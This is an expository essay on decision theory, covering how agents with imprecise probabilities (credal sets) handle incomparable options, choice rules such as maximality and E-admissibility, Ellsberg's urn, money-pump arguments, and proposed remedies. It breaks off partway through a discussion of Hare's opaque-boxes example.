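# How an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose consistently between incomparable options

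## What does it mean for two bets to be incomparable?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know for certain what its options will lead to. The standard answer is that it should maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, and gives each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by the probability of the state that yields it. If an option f yields utility f(s) in state s, its expected utility under a probability function p is

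E_p(f) = Σ p(s) · f(s),

where the sum runs over all the states. This is a single number, so an agent that follows the standard theory can compare any two options whatever: either one is better or the two are equally good. Decision theorists say that such an agent has complete preferences.

Many philosophers doubt that evidence always supports exact probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rise of more than four degrees in global mean surface temperature by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable probability for this, it is hard to see why 0.75001 or 0.7497 would be less reasonable. Theories of imprecise probability therefore represent an agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called its credal set. An option may then have many expected utilities, one for each member of the set, and two members may rank a pair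 of options in opposite ways. When this happens, the options are incomparable for the agent, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. It still has to choose. If it picks arbitrarily every time, it can make a series of trades that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with (if the series is foreseen, it is called a money pump). Much of the literature is about finding a procedure that prevents this.

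### Credal sets and unanimity

Writers often picture a credal set as a committee in which each member stands for one opinion. Mahtani's survey *Imprecise Probabilities* (2019) mentions the philosopher Richard Bradley's similar image of a group of avatars. They usually assume that when the agent learns something, every member updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and the results make up the new credal set.

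An agent can have a credal set without being confused about what it believes. Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", makes this point in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) by distinguishing two conditions. An agent's probabilities are "imprecise" if it has one exact probability but cannot work out what it is, and "indeterminate" if it knows that it has not narrowed the candidates down to one. Most later writers call both conditions "imprecise", but only indeterminacy produces real incomparability. An agent that cannot identify its exact probability still has a complete ranking of the options, even though it cannot tell what that ranking is. Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, argues that even ideal agents, for whom reflection is effortless, may lack an exact probability, because reflection cannot make up for missing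 evidence.

The most common way to derive preferences from a credal set is to demand unanimity. The agent prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility under every member. It is indifferent between them if they have the same expected utility under every member. In all other cases A and B are incomparable, and the agent has what decision theorists call a preferential gap. (Some authors also count A as better if it is higher under some members and lower under none. The two versions differ only where options tie under at least one member.)

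An urn makes this concrete. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are green or blue, in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made an urn of this kind famous in 1961, with other colours. A fully open-minded agent might let the probability of green range all the way from 0 to 2/3, but a credal set with two members is enough to show how incomparability works. The green-heavy member gives (red, green, blue) the probabilities (1/3, 4/9, 2/9), as if the urn held 40 green balls and 20 blue. The blue-heavy member gives (1/3, 2/9, 4/9), as if the numbers were the other way round. With payoffs in units of utility, three simple bets have these expected utilities:

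| Bet | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member |
|---|---|---|
| 18 if green | 8 | 4 |
| 15 if red | 5 | 5 |
| 18 if blue | 4 | 8 |

The green bet is worth 8 under the green-heavy member and 4 under the blue-heavy one, while the red bet is worth 5 under both. The two bets are incomparable because each is better than the other under one of the members.

Summarising the green bet by its range, "somewhere from 4 to 8", loses information. Suppose the agent can have the green bet as it stands, or with a fee of 1, which makes it worth (7, 3). The ranges overlap, from 4 to 8 and from 3 to 7, but the bet without the fee is better under each member, so the agent plainly prefers it. Ranges of probabilities also lose information. Green and blue each have a probability of 2/9 or 4/9, but the two add up to 2/3 under both members, which a list of separate ranges would not record. This is why the Stanford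 Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the set of values for one event as the agent's whole attitude to it.

### How a gap differs from a tie

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or find them incomparable. A standard way to tell these cases apart is the small-improvement test, which improves one option slightly and checks whether the agent now prefers it to the other. An indifferent agent should prefer the improved option, however small the improvement. If the agent still has no preference, the original options were incomparable.

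The two urn bets pass this test. Raising the prize on red from 15 to 18 makes the red bet worth (6, 6), which is better than (5, 5) under both members but still incomparable with the green bet at (8, 4). The prize on red can lie anywhere between 12 and 24 without the agent preferring either bet, because one third of the prize then falls between 4 and 8. A sure payment of 5, by contrast, ties with the bet of 15 on red. Both are worth (5, 5), so the agent is indifferent between them, and an extra penny on either would decide the choice. The difference between indifference and incomparability can therefore show up in how an agent responds to sweetenings (slightly better versions of an option) and sourings (slightly worse ones), which answers the old objection that it could never show up in what an agent does.

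*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the argument to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career may still not seem better than the musical one.

The step from "the improvement did not settle it" to "it was not a tie" assumes that whoever prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, must also prefer A+ to B. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the test is valid exactly when this form of transitivity holds among the three options. They then consider an observer who does not assume it, and who knows only that the agent prefers A+ to A, has no strict preference between A and B, and does not prefer A+ to B. The agent could then be indifferent between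 A and B, and also between A+ and B. Its preferences would be complete, though not transitive, and would contain no cycle of strict preferences, so from any of these options it could choose one that it likes at least as much as every other. On this view, the test need not reveal incompleteness.

The gapless agent just described is the one with a problem. It regards A as at least as good as B and B as at least as good as A+, but it strictly prefers A+ to A. Economists call preferences Suzumura-consistent if, whenever a chain of "at least as good as" judgements leads from one option to another, the agent does not strictly prefer the last option to the first. The gapless agent's preferences violate this condition by forming a loop, which an exploiter could use against it. An agent with a gap between A and B can satisfy the condition. Van Hees and colleagues therefore suggest that the test reveals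 a problem for rational choice only if the agent's preferences are complete, although an agent with gaps can still lose by picking arbitrarily.

The criticism matters most for an observer who wants to infer gaps in an agent's preferences from its choices. It has less force in the urn example. If an agent's preferences come from unanimity over a credal set, the disputed premise follows from arithmetic. If A+ exceeds A and A equals B under every member of the set, then A+ also exceeds B under every member. For such an agent, insensitivity to a small improvement does prove a gap.

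### Gaps that come from values

Someone who knew exactly how each of Raz's two careers would go might still be unable to rank them, because it is not settled how much musical achievement matters relative to professional standing. Weirich describes a college graduate deciding whether to enter medical school. She may lack the evidence to assign an exact probability to succeeding there and the experience to assign an exact utility to life as a physician.

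The general model therefore represents the agent by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. Each option has an expected utility under each pair, and the agent prefers A to B if A has the higher expected utility under every pair. A credal set with settled utilities is the special case in which all the pairs share one utility function. In Raz's careers example, the pairs share one probability function but have different utility functions.

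It also matters which pairs of probabilities and utilities are in the set. Levi combines every permissible probability with every permissible utility, which can eliminate preferences. Suppose a ticket gives an apple if it rains and a pear if it does not. In one pair, rain has a probability of 90 per cent, an apple has a utility of 1 and a pear has a utility of 0. In another, rain has a probability of 10 per cent, an apple has a utility of 0 and a pear has a utility of 1. A plum has a utility of 0.5 in both. The ticket's expected utility is 0.9 under either pair, so it is better than the plum under both. But if the first probability is combined with the second utility, the ticket's expected utility is only 0.1. Once that pair is in the set, the agent no longer prefers the ticket to the plum. Levi acknowledges a theorem of this kind as a serious objection and answers it elsewhere.

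### Rules for a single choice

Unanimity says which options the agent prefers. It does not yet say which ones the agent may choose, and theorists have proposed several rules for that. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six on one numerical example. Four rules matter most for what follows:

- **Maximality.** The agent may choose an option if no available option beats it under every member.
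- **Strong maximality.** The agent may choose an option only if maximality allows it, and it must accept or reject together any options between which it is indifferent.
- **E-admissibility.** The agent may choose an option if that option is best under at least one member.
- **The worst-case rule.** The agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the credal set and takes the highest. The literature also calls this maxmin expected utility, or Gamma-maximin.

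Richard Bradley proposed strong maximality, which differs from plain maximality only when preferences are not transitive. Under strong maximality, the gapless agent above must reject A because it prefers A+. It must then reject B because B ties with A, and then A+ because A+ ties with B, which leaves no options. Unanimity preferences are transitive, so the two rules allow the same choices for them.

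Maximality and E-admissibility also agree whenever there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the probability of an event H is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. X pays 1 if H happens, Y pays 1 if it does not, and Z pays 0.4 for certain.

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Best under some member? | Beaten by one rival under every member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
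| X | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | No |

Whatever the probability of H, either X or Y is worth at least 0.5, so Z is never best. But X is worth less than Z when the probability of H is below 0.4, and Y is worth less than Z when that probability is above 0.6, so neither beats Z at every probability. Maximality allows all three options, E-admissibility allows only X and Y, and the worst-case rule requires Z. Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory*, uses the same case with a slightly wider range of probabilities to show that the three rules can give three different answers.

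Maximality and E-admissibility disagree over Z because their definitions put two quantifiers in a different order. Maximality excludes an option if a single rival beats it under every member. E-admissibility excludes an option if some rival beats it under each member, even if the rival differs between members.

Levi defends E-admissibility on the ground that, although the agent is in doubt about which member to use, on each member it has not ruled out some other option is better than Z. Levi compares this with belief: nobody should judge a proposition true if it is not even possibly true by their own lights, and nobody should treat an option as fit for choice if no permissible way of calculating makes it optimal. Levi also objects that maximality ignores information about how good the options are. If the sure payment rises from 0.4 to 0.55, Z becomes best whenever the probability of H is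 between 0.45 and 0.55, which seems a relevant change. E-admissibility then permits Z, having excluded it before. Maximality permits Z at both payments, because it uses only pairwise comparisons, and those remain inconclusive.

The option of tossing a coin gives E-admissibility some further support. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between X and Y, its expected utility is 0.5 whatever the probability of H, which is better than Z under every member of the credal set. Seidenfeld cites a general theorem by the economist David Pearce: with finitely many states and settled utilities, any option that is not best under any probability function does worse than some random mixture of the available options. If all such mixtures are also available, and given mild conditions on the credal set, maximality and E-admissibility allow exactly the same choices. The statistician Peter Walley, who favours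 maximality, thought it reasonable to assume that the mixtures are available. Levi replies that they usually are not, and that if they always were, nobody could ever choose between just two options. Maximality already excludes Z when the agent can toss a coin, but otherwise no available option is better than Z under every member, and the case against choosing Z rests only on Levi's principle.

On the other side, Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), argues that E-admissibility violates a plausible requirement called union consistency, which says that an option acceptable in each of two menus should remain acceptable when the menus are merged. E-admissibility can permit Z when the only alternative is X, and also when the only alternative is Y, but forbid Z when all three are available. Maximality never violates union consistency. Levi accepts that E-admissibility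 does, but denies that this is a fault. For him, choosing an option commits the agent only to its being best on one permissible view, and an option can lose that status when another is added to the menu. Siding with Levi or Bradley seems to depend on whether one thinks an option can become unacceptable without any particular alternative being better than it.

Bradley treats maximality as a necessary condition for choosing an option, but not a sufficient one. Suppose a coin's bias is entirely unknown. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays 1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny bonus whatever happens. The ten-toss bet is better only if the coin is almost certain to land heads or almost certain to land tails, yet both maximality and E-admissibility allow the agent to choose it. So the agent should reject the options that maximality rules out, but need not consider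 all the remaining ones acceptable.

The worst-case rule avoids this permissiveness by giving each option a single number, so it can rank them all. In the urn example, it ranks the bet of 15 on red, worth 5 at worst, above the bet of 18 on green, worth 4 at worst. One of Bradley's two objections is that, without the bonus on the ten-toss bet, the rule treats the two coin bets as equal. Both are worth 0 at worst, but the single-toss bet is never worse than the ten-toss bet and is usually better.

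The other objection concerns independence, the principle that a payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Suppose the agent must choose between c, which pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and d, which pays 2 on heads and 8 on tails, with a coin of unknown bias. At worst c is worth 0 and d is worth 2, so the rule favours d. Now let a fair die decide whether the choice counts. If the die lands odd, the agent receives what it chose. If it lands even, the agent receives 6 on tails and nothing on heads, whatever it chose. Averaged over the die, c is worth 5 on heads and 3 on tails, while d is worth 1 on heads and 7 on tails. The rule now favours c, because the shared payoff comes on tails, where c pays nothing. This sensitivity to shared payoffs also causes trouble when the agent learns something partway through a series of bets.

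Levi allows worst-case reasoning a smaller role, as one possible way to choose among the E-admissible options. An agent that uses it this way chooses Z over X, because Z has the better worst case. If Y is also available, Z is no longer E-admissible, so the agent chooses X or Y instead. Oddly, adding Y can therefore move the agent from Z to X, even if it has no intention of taking Y.

### Ellsberg's choices

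Much of the worst-case rule's appeal comes from how people bet on the urn. When every bet pays the same prize, many people bet on red rather than green, and many of the same people bet on "green or blue" rather than "red or blue". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know, since 30 of the 90 balls are red and the other 60 are green or blue.

No single probability function yields both choices. If r, g and b are the probabilities of the three colours, an expected-utility maximiser who prefers the bet on red must have r > g. If it also prefers "green or blue" to "red or blue", it must have g + b > r + b, so g > r, which contradicts the first preference. Caution about money does not explain the choices either, because each bet pays either the prize or nothing, so the bet with the better chance of the prize has the higher expected utility however much the agent values the prize.

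In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg found the choices "deliberate and orderly", although they violate the axioms from which Savage had derived expected utility. Savage made such choices too when Ellsberg put the problem to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as a robust finding among many, but far from all, experimental subjects, and cites more recent experiments in which they were rarer than economists had supposed. It also reports a rival explanation from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet may have rigged it, and subjects may bring a sensible suspicion of unknown odds into a laboratory where it does not apply. If they are right, we can learn little about rational belief from the choices.

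Credal sets make room for the pattern, but unanimity alone does not produce it. With a prize of 18, the four bets have these values under the two members of the urn's credal set:

| Bet | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Green or blue | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Red or blue | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The bets on red and green are incomparable, and so are the two bets on a pair of colours. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both the Ellsberg choices and the reverse. The worst-case rule requires the Ellsberg choices, since 6 exceeds 4 and 12 exceeds 10. An agent that follows this rule is ambiguity-averse, meaning that it prefers known chances to unknown ones, both when it bets on a colour and when it bets against one. Ellsberg himself gave a milder explanation, in which people do not expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes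 were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

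## What goes wrong if the agent picks case by case?

Maximality lets an agent take either of two incomparable bets, so the simplest procedure is to pick one arbitrarily each time. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* shows that a weak assumption is enough to permit this. The assumption is that, when only the goodness of two options matters, a person ought to choose one exactly when it is better than the other. If neither is better, either choice is therefore permissible. Picking arbitrarily does no harm in a single choice, but it can in a series of choices, because a small improvement that would break a tie may leave two incomparable options incomparable.

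### A chain of swaps

If A ties with B and B ties with C, all three have the same expected utility under every member of the credal set. An agent can therefore swap tied options as often as it likes and still hold something just as good. Incomparability is not transitive in this way. An example comes from the discussion below *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It uses three bets on the urn:

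| Bet | Green-heavy member | Blue-heavy member |
|---|---|---|
| 18 if green | 8 | 4 |
| 15 if red | 5 | 5 |
| 15 if green | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The agent starts with the bet of 18 on green. A trader offers 15 on red in exchange, and since the two bets are incomparable, the agent may accept. The trader then offers 15 on green for the bet on red. These bets are incomparable too, so the agent may accept again. It is now betting on green again, but for a prize that is 3 lower, and has received nothing in return. The last bet is worse than the first under both members.

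The first swap is an improvement under the blue-heavy member and the second under the green-heavy member, but neither member favours both. The agent went wrong by relying on one member for the first swap and the other for the second.

This is an instance of the single-souring money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent can keep A or trade it for B. If it trades, it can then keep B or trade it for a soured (worse) version of A. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because otherwise it might lose only because the trader knew more than it did.

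In a forcing money pump, an agent that considers each offer on its own must make every trade to follow its preferences. Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the original offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original offer to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the academic has the original contract and $60 less. The single-souring pump is non-forcing because the agent could have kept its bet on green, or stopped at the bet on red, without acting against any preference.

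### A sure gain the agent turns down

The agent could stop the chain by refusing to swap unless the new option is better or exactly as good. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, attributes this policy, a "status quo bias", to Nicolas Espinoza. The policy fails when the chain leads to a better option. Suppose the agent holds 15 on green and can swap it for 15 on red, which it could then swap for 18 on green. Under this policy, it refuses the first swap and never reaches the better bet. *Why Not Subagents*, another LessWrong essay, calls this a single-sweetening money pump. To avoid it, the agent has to recognise that it can make the two swaps in sequence.

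Valuing every bet at its worst case leads to a similar loss. In the discussion of the urn, a critic proposes three tickets, each paying 9 if the ball is a particular colour. The green and blue tickets cost 2.50 each and the red ticket costs 3.01. The green and blue tickets are worth at least 2 each, and the red ticket is worth exactly 3, so an agent that considers them separately at their worst-case values refuses all three. Together they cost 8.01 and one of them is certain to pay 9, so the agent has turned down a sure gain of 0.99.

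An agent with a single probability function could not refuse all three tickets. Its probabilities for the colours add up to 1, so its values for the tickets add up to 9, and at least one ticket must be worth more than its price. The worst-case values add up to only 7, because the agent uses the blue-heavy member to value the green ticket and the green-heavy member to value the blue one. Unanimity with arbitrary picking also permits all three refusals. For example, buying the green ticket at 2.50 has an expected gain of 1.50 under one member and an expected loss of 0.50 under the other. Buying it is therefore incomparable with buying nothing, so the agent may refuse it.

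The essay replies that an agent given the green and blue offers together would buy both. The pair costs 5 and is worth 6 under both members, and the red ticket is a poor buy at 3.01 anyway. The agent refuses them separately only if it cannot count on the second offer. The essay compares this to someone who values a pair of boots at $30, refuses a left boot at $14.50, and is then offered the right boot at the same price when it is too late to buy the left one. They have missed a pair for $29, but they had no reason to expect they could complete it.

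This is a good defence when the later offers are a surprise, but it does not help an agent that knows all three tickets are coming and still values each by itself. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that an agent without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

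### Constraints on a remedy

Decision theorists judge proposed remedies by several constraints. Two of them concern an agent's preferences at one time, and so apply even to single choices:

- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that prefers 18 on green to 15 on green, and 15 on green to 12 on green, must prefer 18 on green to 12 on green.
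- **Independence.** A payoff common to two options should not affect the choice between them. Savage's version is often called the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's choices violate it, because adding the same prize on blue to the bets on red and green turns them into "red or blue" and "green or blue", which should not reverse the preference.

The other five concern several choices taken together, or choices made before and after the agent learns something:

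- **No sure loss.** The agent should not accept bets that together leave it worse off whatever happens. If the green and blue tickets cost 3.50 each and the red one costs 2.99, an agent that picks case by case may buy all three, paying 9.99 for a certain 9.
- **No missed sure gain.** The agent should not refuse bets that together would leave it better off whatever happens. Refusing all three tickets at 2.50, 2.50 and 3.01 violates this constraint.
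- **Dynamic consistency.** A plan that the agent judges best at the start should still seem best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose the agent will win 18 if the ball is blue, and must otherwise choose between 18 on red and 18 on green. Under the worst-case rule, it plans to choose green, because that plan is worth 12 at worst and the alternative 10. If it then learns that the ball is not blue, red is worth about 7.7 at worst and green 7.2, so it switches to red.
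- **Separability.** What it is rational to choose now should depend only on the options still open. An agent choosing between 15 on red and 15 on green should not care whether it gave up 18 on green to get there or was handed the bet on red as a gift.
- **Never paying to avoid free information.** The agent should not give up anything to remain ignorant of something it could learn at no cost. The agent that switches to red violates this constraint if it foresees the switch. Choosing green before it hears whether the ball is blue is worth 12 at worst, and hearing first is worth only 10, so it would pay 1 to choose in ignorance.

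*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) distinguishes independence from the weaker requirement that once an agent learns that some states are impossible, payoffs in those states should no longer affect its preferences. Many theories of ambiguity aversion include this requirement but still allow shared payoffs in those states to affect preferences while the states remain possible.

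Avoiding sure loss is fairly easy on its own. If an agent accepts only bets with a non-negative expected value under every probability function in its set, their total has a non-negative expected value under every function too, so it cannot be a certain loss. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) credits a more general result to the statistician Peter Walley and gives the intuition behind it: imprecise probabilities lead to more cautious betting than exact ones, so if exact probabilities are safe from sure loss, imprecise ones must be too.

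The LessWrong author's prices are an example of this caution. With no other bets outstanding, the author would buy a ticket paying 9 on green for 2 and sell one for 4. The author would buy a ticket on "red or green" for 5 and sell one for 7, and would buy or sell a ticket on red for 3. A critic tried to find a sure profit by selling the author separate tickets on red and green and buying back the joint ticket for less. This fails because the author would pay at most 5 for the two separate tickets and would not sell the joint one for less than 7. Because of the same gap between buying and selling prices, the author also turns down profitable tickets offered one at a time.

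### How much does exploitability prove?

The single-souring pump is an unreliable way of making money. Gustafsson points out that the agent may decline the second trade, in which case the trader has only exchanged one bet for another. The pump is still a problem for the agent, because the agent may end up with less than it could have kept, even though it hasn't violated any of its preferences.

Peterson argues that a theory should be rejected if it permits a series of choices that the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss, even if it doesn't require them. He applies this argument to prospectism, a view the philosopher Caspar Hare proposed for preferences with gaps. Prospectism permits an agent to choose an option if it has the highest expected utility on some way of completing the agent's preferences. Peterson shows that it therefore permits a series of choices of this kind.

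This objection also applies to maximality and E-admissibility when an agent uses them case by case. But a theory that permits a bad series of choices does not recommend it, and the agent could adopt a further rule that excludes the series without requiring the agent to act against any preference. Gustafsson accepts that such requirements might block non-forcing pumps. So the fact that maximality permits losses is stronger evidence that it is an incomplete guide to sequences of choices than that gaps in preferences are irrational.

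Some philosophers deny that the permitted series is a problem, but their arguments, though plausible for careers, do not apply to the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses someone who gives up law for music and later takes a slightly worse legal career. Broome finds this puzzling only if the person has not repudiated the earlier choice, since people may change their minds. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that a career needs commitment to succeed, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons against constantly switching. In the urn case, the agent's beliefs and values stay the same between the swaps, and holding a bet on red for longer does not increase its payout.

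Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that we can show cyclic preferences are irrational without appealing to the threat of exploitation. If the academic were offered all three contracts at once, they would prefer another contract to whichever one they chose. An agent with gaps passes this test. If it is offered all three bets from the chain at once, it can choose 18 on green or 15 on red without preferring another bet to its choice. So if its series of swaps is irrational, the problem must be how its choices combine over time.

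Philosophers disagree about whether a series of choices can be irrational when none of its steps is. Gustafsson says that it cannot, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample with the same structure as the urn example, in which an agent is undecided between two rankings. One ranking supports the first swap and the other supports the second, but both place the final option below the original. Rabinowicz concludes that each swap is permissible and only the series is irrational. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the series has no practical use if it doesn't rule out any particular choice, because an agent can act only at particular moments.

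An agent with foresight can sometimes avoid this. If it uses backward induction, it works out what it would do at the last choice it might face and takes that prediction into account when making earlier choices. The academic could then see that a second switch would lead back to the original contract at a total cost of $60. They would stop after the first switch and keep the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the contract they started with. But foresight does not always protect an agent with cyclic preferences. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works against agents who use backward induction. It avoids the doubtful assumption, made by earlier pumps of this kind, that an agent would go on choosing rationally, and trusting itself to do so, even after an irrational choice.

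In the single-souring pump, backward induction cannot be used to predict the agent's final choice, because that choice is between 15 on red and 15 on green, which are incomparable, and the agent might take either. Gustafsson argues that the agent should therefore refuse the first swap. If it makes both swaps, the series is irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational. By separability it cannot be the second, because 18 on green is no longer available by then, so it must be the first. Whether the first swap is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so that swap is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at 15 on red.

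Refusing the first trade does not always protect the agent. Suppose it must choose between two doors. The first offers a choice between 15 on green and 15 on red, and the second offers a choice between 18 on green and 14 on red. Whichever door it takes, it may then pick a bet that is worse than one behind the other door. Gustafsson also exploits the agent's caution in a longer, forcing pump called the Precaution Money Pump.

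The argument for refusing the first trade applies even to an agent that is certain it would keep the bet on red. This is odd, because the trade seems safe for such an agent. Gustafsson answers that being certain what one will do does not make it irrational to do something else later. The trade would be safe if the agent had a rule for choosing when it prefers neither option, and if breaking that rule would be irrational. But Gustafsson points out that this conflicts with separability, because the agent would then have a reason to reject 15 on green even though it does not prefer the bet on red.

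## Can the agent adopt one probability, or toss a coin?

In the chain of swaps, the agent loses because it uses the blue-heavy member of its credal set for the first swap and the green-heavy member for the second. The simplest remedy is to pick one member and use it to maximise expected utility in every choice.

An agent that adopts the green-heavy member ranks 18 on green highest, so it refuses the first swap and keeps its original bet. An agent that adopts the blue-heavy member ranks 15 on red highest, so it swaps to red and then refuses 15 on green. Neither agent is pumped. But if the agent picks a new member before each choice, it may pick the blue-heavy one first and the green-heavy one second, in which case the pump works again.

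The protection extends to any series of swaps. An agent that sticks to one member makes only swaps that are at least as good under that member, so it can never end up with a bet that is worse under that member than the one it started with. Since 15 on green is worse than 18 on green under every member, no such series leads from 18 on green to 15 on green.

An agent that adopts one probability function from its set is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser and meets all the constraints on a remedy. It also doesn't act against any preference it had before, because it preferred A to B only if A was better under every function in the set, including the one it adopted. If the gaps in its preferences come from its values, it can adopt one pair of a probability function and a utility function. This gives it a completion of its preferences, which is a complete ordering that keeps every strict preference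 it already had.

### The price of a single member

Nothing in the agent's evidence favours 40 green balls and 20 blue over the reverse, so its choice of member is arbitrary, yet that choice can greatly affect which bets it accepts. An agent that has adopted the green-heavy member would pay a fee of 1.90 to exchange 18 on red for 18 on green. Under the blue-heavy member, this replaces a bet worth 6 with one worth 2.10 after the fee. A wider credal set can lead to larger losses. If the probability of green can be anything from 0 to 2/3, an agent that adopted the member giving green a probability of 0 would sell any number of tickets on green for a penny each.

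The agent also no longer makes both Ellsberg choices, since no single probability function yields both. If it adopts the green-heavy function, it bets on green rather than red, and if it adopts the blue-heavy function, it bets on "red or blue" rather than "green or blue".

The agent could also average the members, but in most real problems it would have to choose the weights arbitrarily. Here, symmetry can fix them. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* argues that if an agent's information would be the same with green and blue exchanged, its decisions should be the same too. Weighting the two members equally respects this symmetry and gives each colour a probability of 1/3.

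With the averaged probability, a bet that pays 18 on red and one that pays 18 on green are both worth 6, and the two-colour bets are both worth 12. An agent could therefore make the Ellsberg choices by breaking ties in favour of known chances. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, argues that this is not real ambiguity aversion, because the slightest improvement to the bet with unknown chances overturns it. If the prize on green rises to 18.30, the green bet is worth 6.10 and the agent must take it, whereas someone who dislikes unknown chances would still bet on red.

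The agent must also average only once. Suppose it will bet on red or green if it learns that the ball is not blue, and the prize is 18 for red or 18.50 for green. Under the average probabilities, planning to bet on green has an expected value of 6.17, against 6 for red, so the agent plans to bet on green. When it learns that the ball is not blue, the probability of green becomes 4/7 under the green-heavy member and 2/5 under the blue-heavy one, which average to 17/35. If the agent uses this new average, red is worth 9.26 and green 8.99, so it abandons its plan. It keeps to the plan only if it updates the original average and ignores the members from then on.

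Lennertz (2022) asks why, if someone must always act on one particular member of the credal set, or on the midpoint of a range, that isn't simply their precise state of belief. One could answer that the credal set still describes what the evidence supports, and that the agent could return to it and choose again. But the agent would bet no differently from one that had exact probabilities all along.

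### Moss and changing one's mind

Sarah Moss proposes a looser commitment in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015). An agent identifies with one member of its credal set and acts on it, but may later change its mind and identify with another. Moss compares this to how people act in moral dilemmas. As Bradley explains the account, these changes of mind are rare and not systematic or strategic.

Moss was considering Elga's pair of bets on a proposition h, about which the agent knows nothing. The first bet loses 10 if h is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second wins 15 if h is true and loses 10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. If the probability of h is p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. At least one bet is therefore worth accepting at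 every value of p, and an agent can refuse both only by switching to a different member of her set of probabilities between the offers. On Moss's account this would be unusual, because the offers come in quick succession.

In the urn chain, an agent that identifies with the blue-heavy member throughout stops at 15 on red. If it changes its mind before the second offer, it ends up with 15 on green. Such losses become rare, but the account doesn't count them as irrational, and a patient trader might still profit by spacing out the offers. A change of mind might excuse such a loss in the case of the two careers, but in the urn case the agent has no new evidence or experience to prompt the change.

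Moss's account offers an answer to Gustafsson, who objected that a rule for choosing between incomparable options would conflict with separability. Whether the agent takes 15 on red or 15 on green depends on the member it identifies with now, not on the bet it gave up earlier. But Gustafsson could ask whether identifying with the blue-heavy member amounts to preferring the bet on red. If so, the agent has complete preferences while the identification lasts. If not, the agent is again rejecting one option without preferring the other.

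Bradley's main objection concerns two Ellsberg choices made in sequence. Someone will draw two balls from the urn, replacing the first before drawing the second. The agent chooses between red and green for the first draw, then between "green or blue" and "red or blue" for the second, and learns nothing in between. A member that favours red over green also favours "red or blue" over "green or blue". An agent that identifies with one member at a time would therefore have to change members between the two decisions to make both Ellsberg choices, and would have to change every time to make them reliably. Moss excludes systematic switching. This also prevents the agent from refusing both of Elga's bets.

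Defenders of the account could deny that ambiguity aversion is rational. Bradley admits to having no decisive argument against this, but points out that writers often use Ellsberg's choices to motivate imprecise probabilities. The denial is easier to accept for someone who has other reasons to accept gaps, such as missing evidence or an unsettled balance between music and professional standing. A person who cannot rank Raz's two careers has no pattern of ambiguity-averse bets to preserve, and sticking with one completion may suit them well.

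### Hare's opaque boxes

Prospectism, the view that Peterson criticised, gives the agent even more freedom. The agent may act on any completion of its preferences, and on a different one next time. Hare (2010) introduced the view in *Take the sugar*, through a problem about options that remain incomparable even when one is slightly improved.

Suppose an agent has no preference between two items, A and B, and still has none if a dollar is added to either. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in the left-hand of two opaque boxes, puts the other in the right-hand box, and then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The agent sees where the dollar goes but does not know which item is in which box. It may take one box.

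| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left box | B | A |

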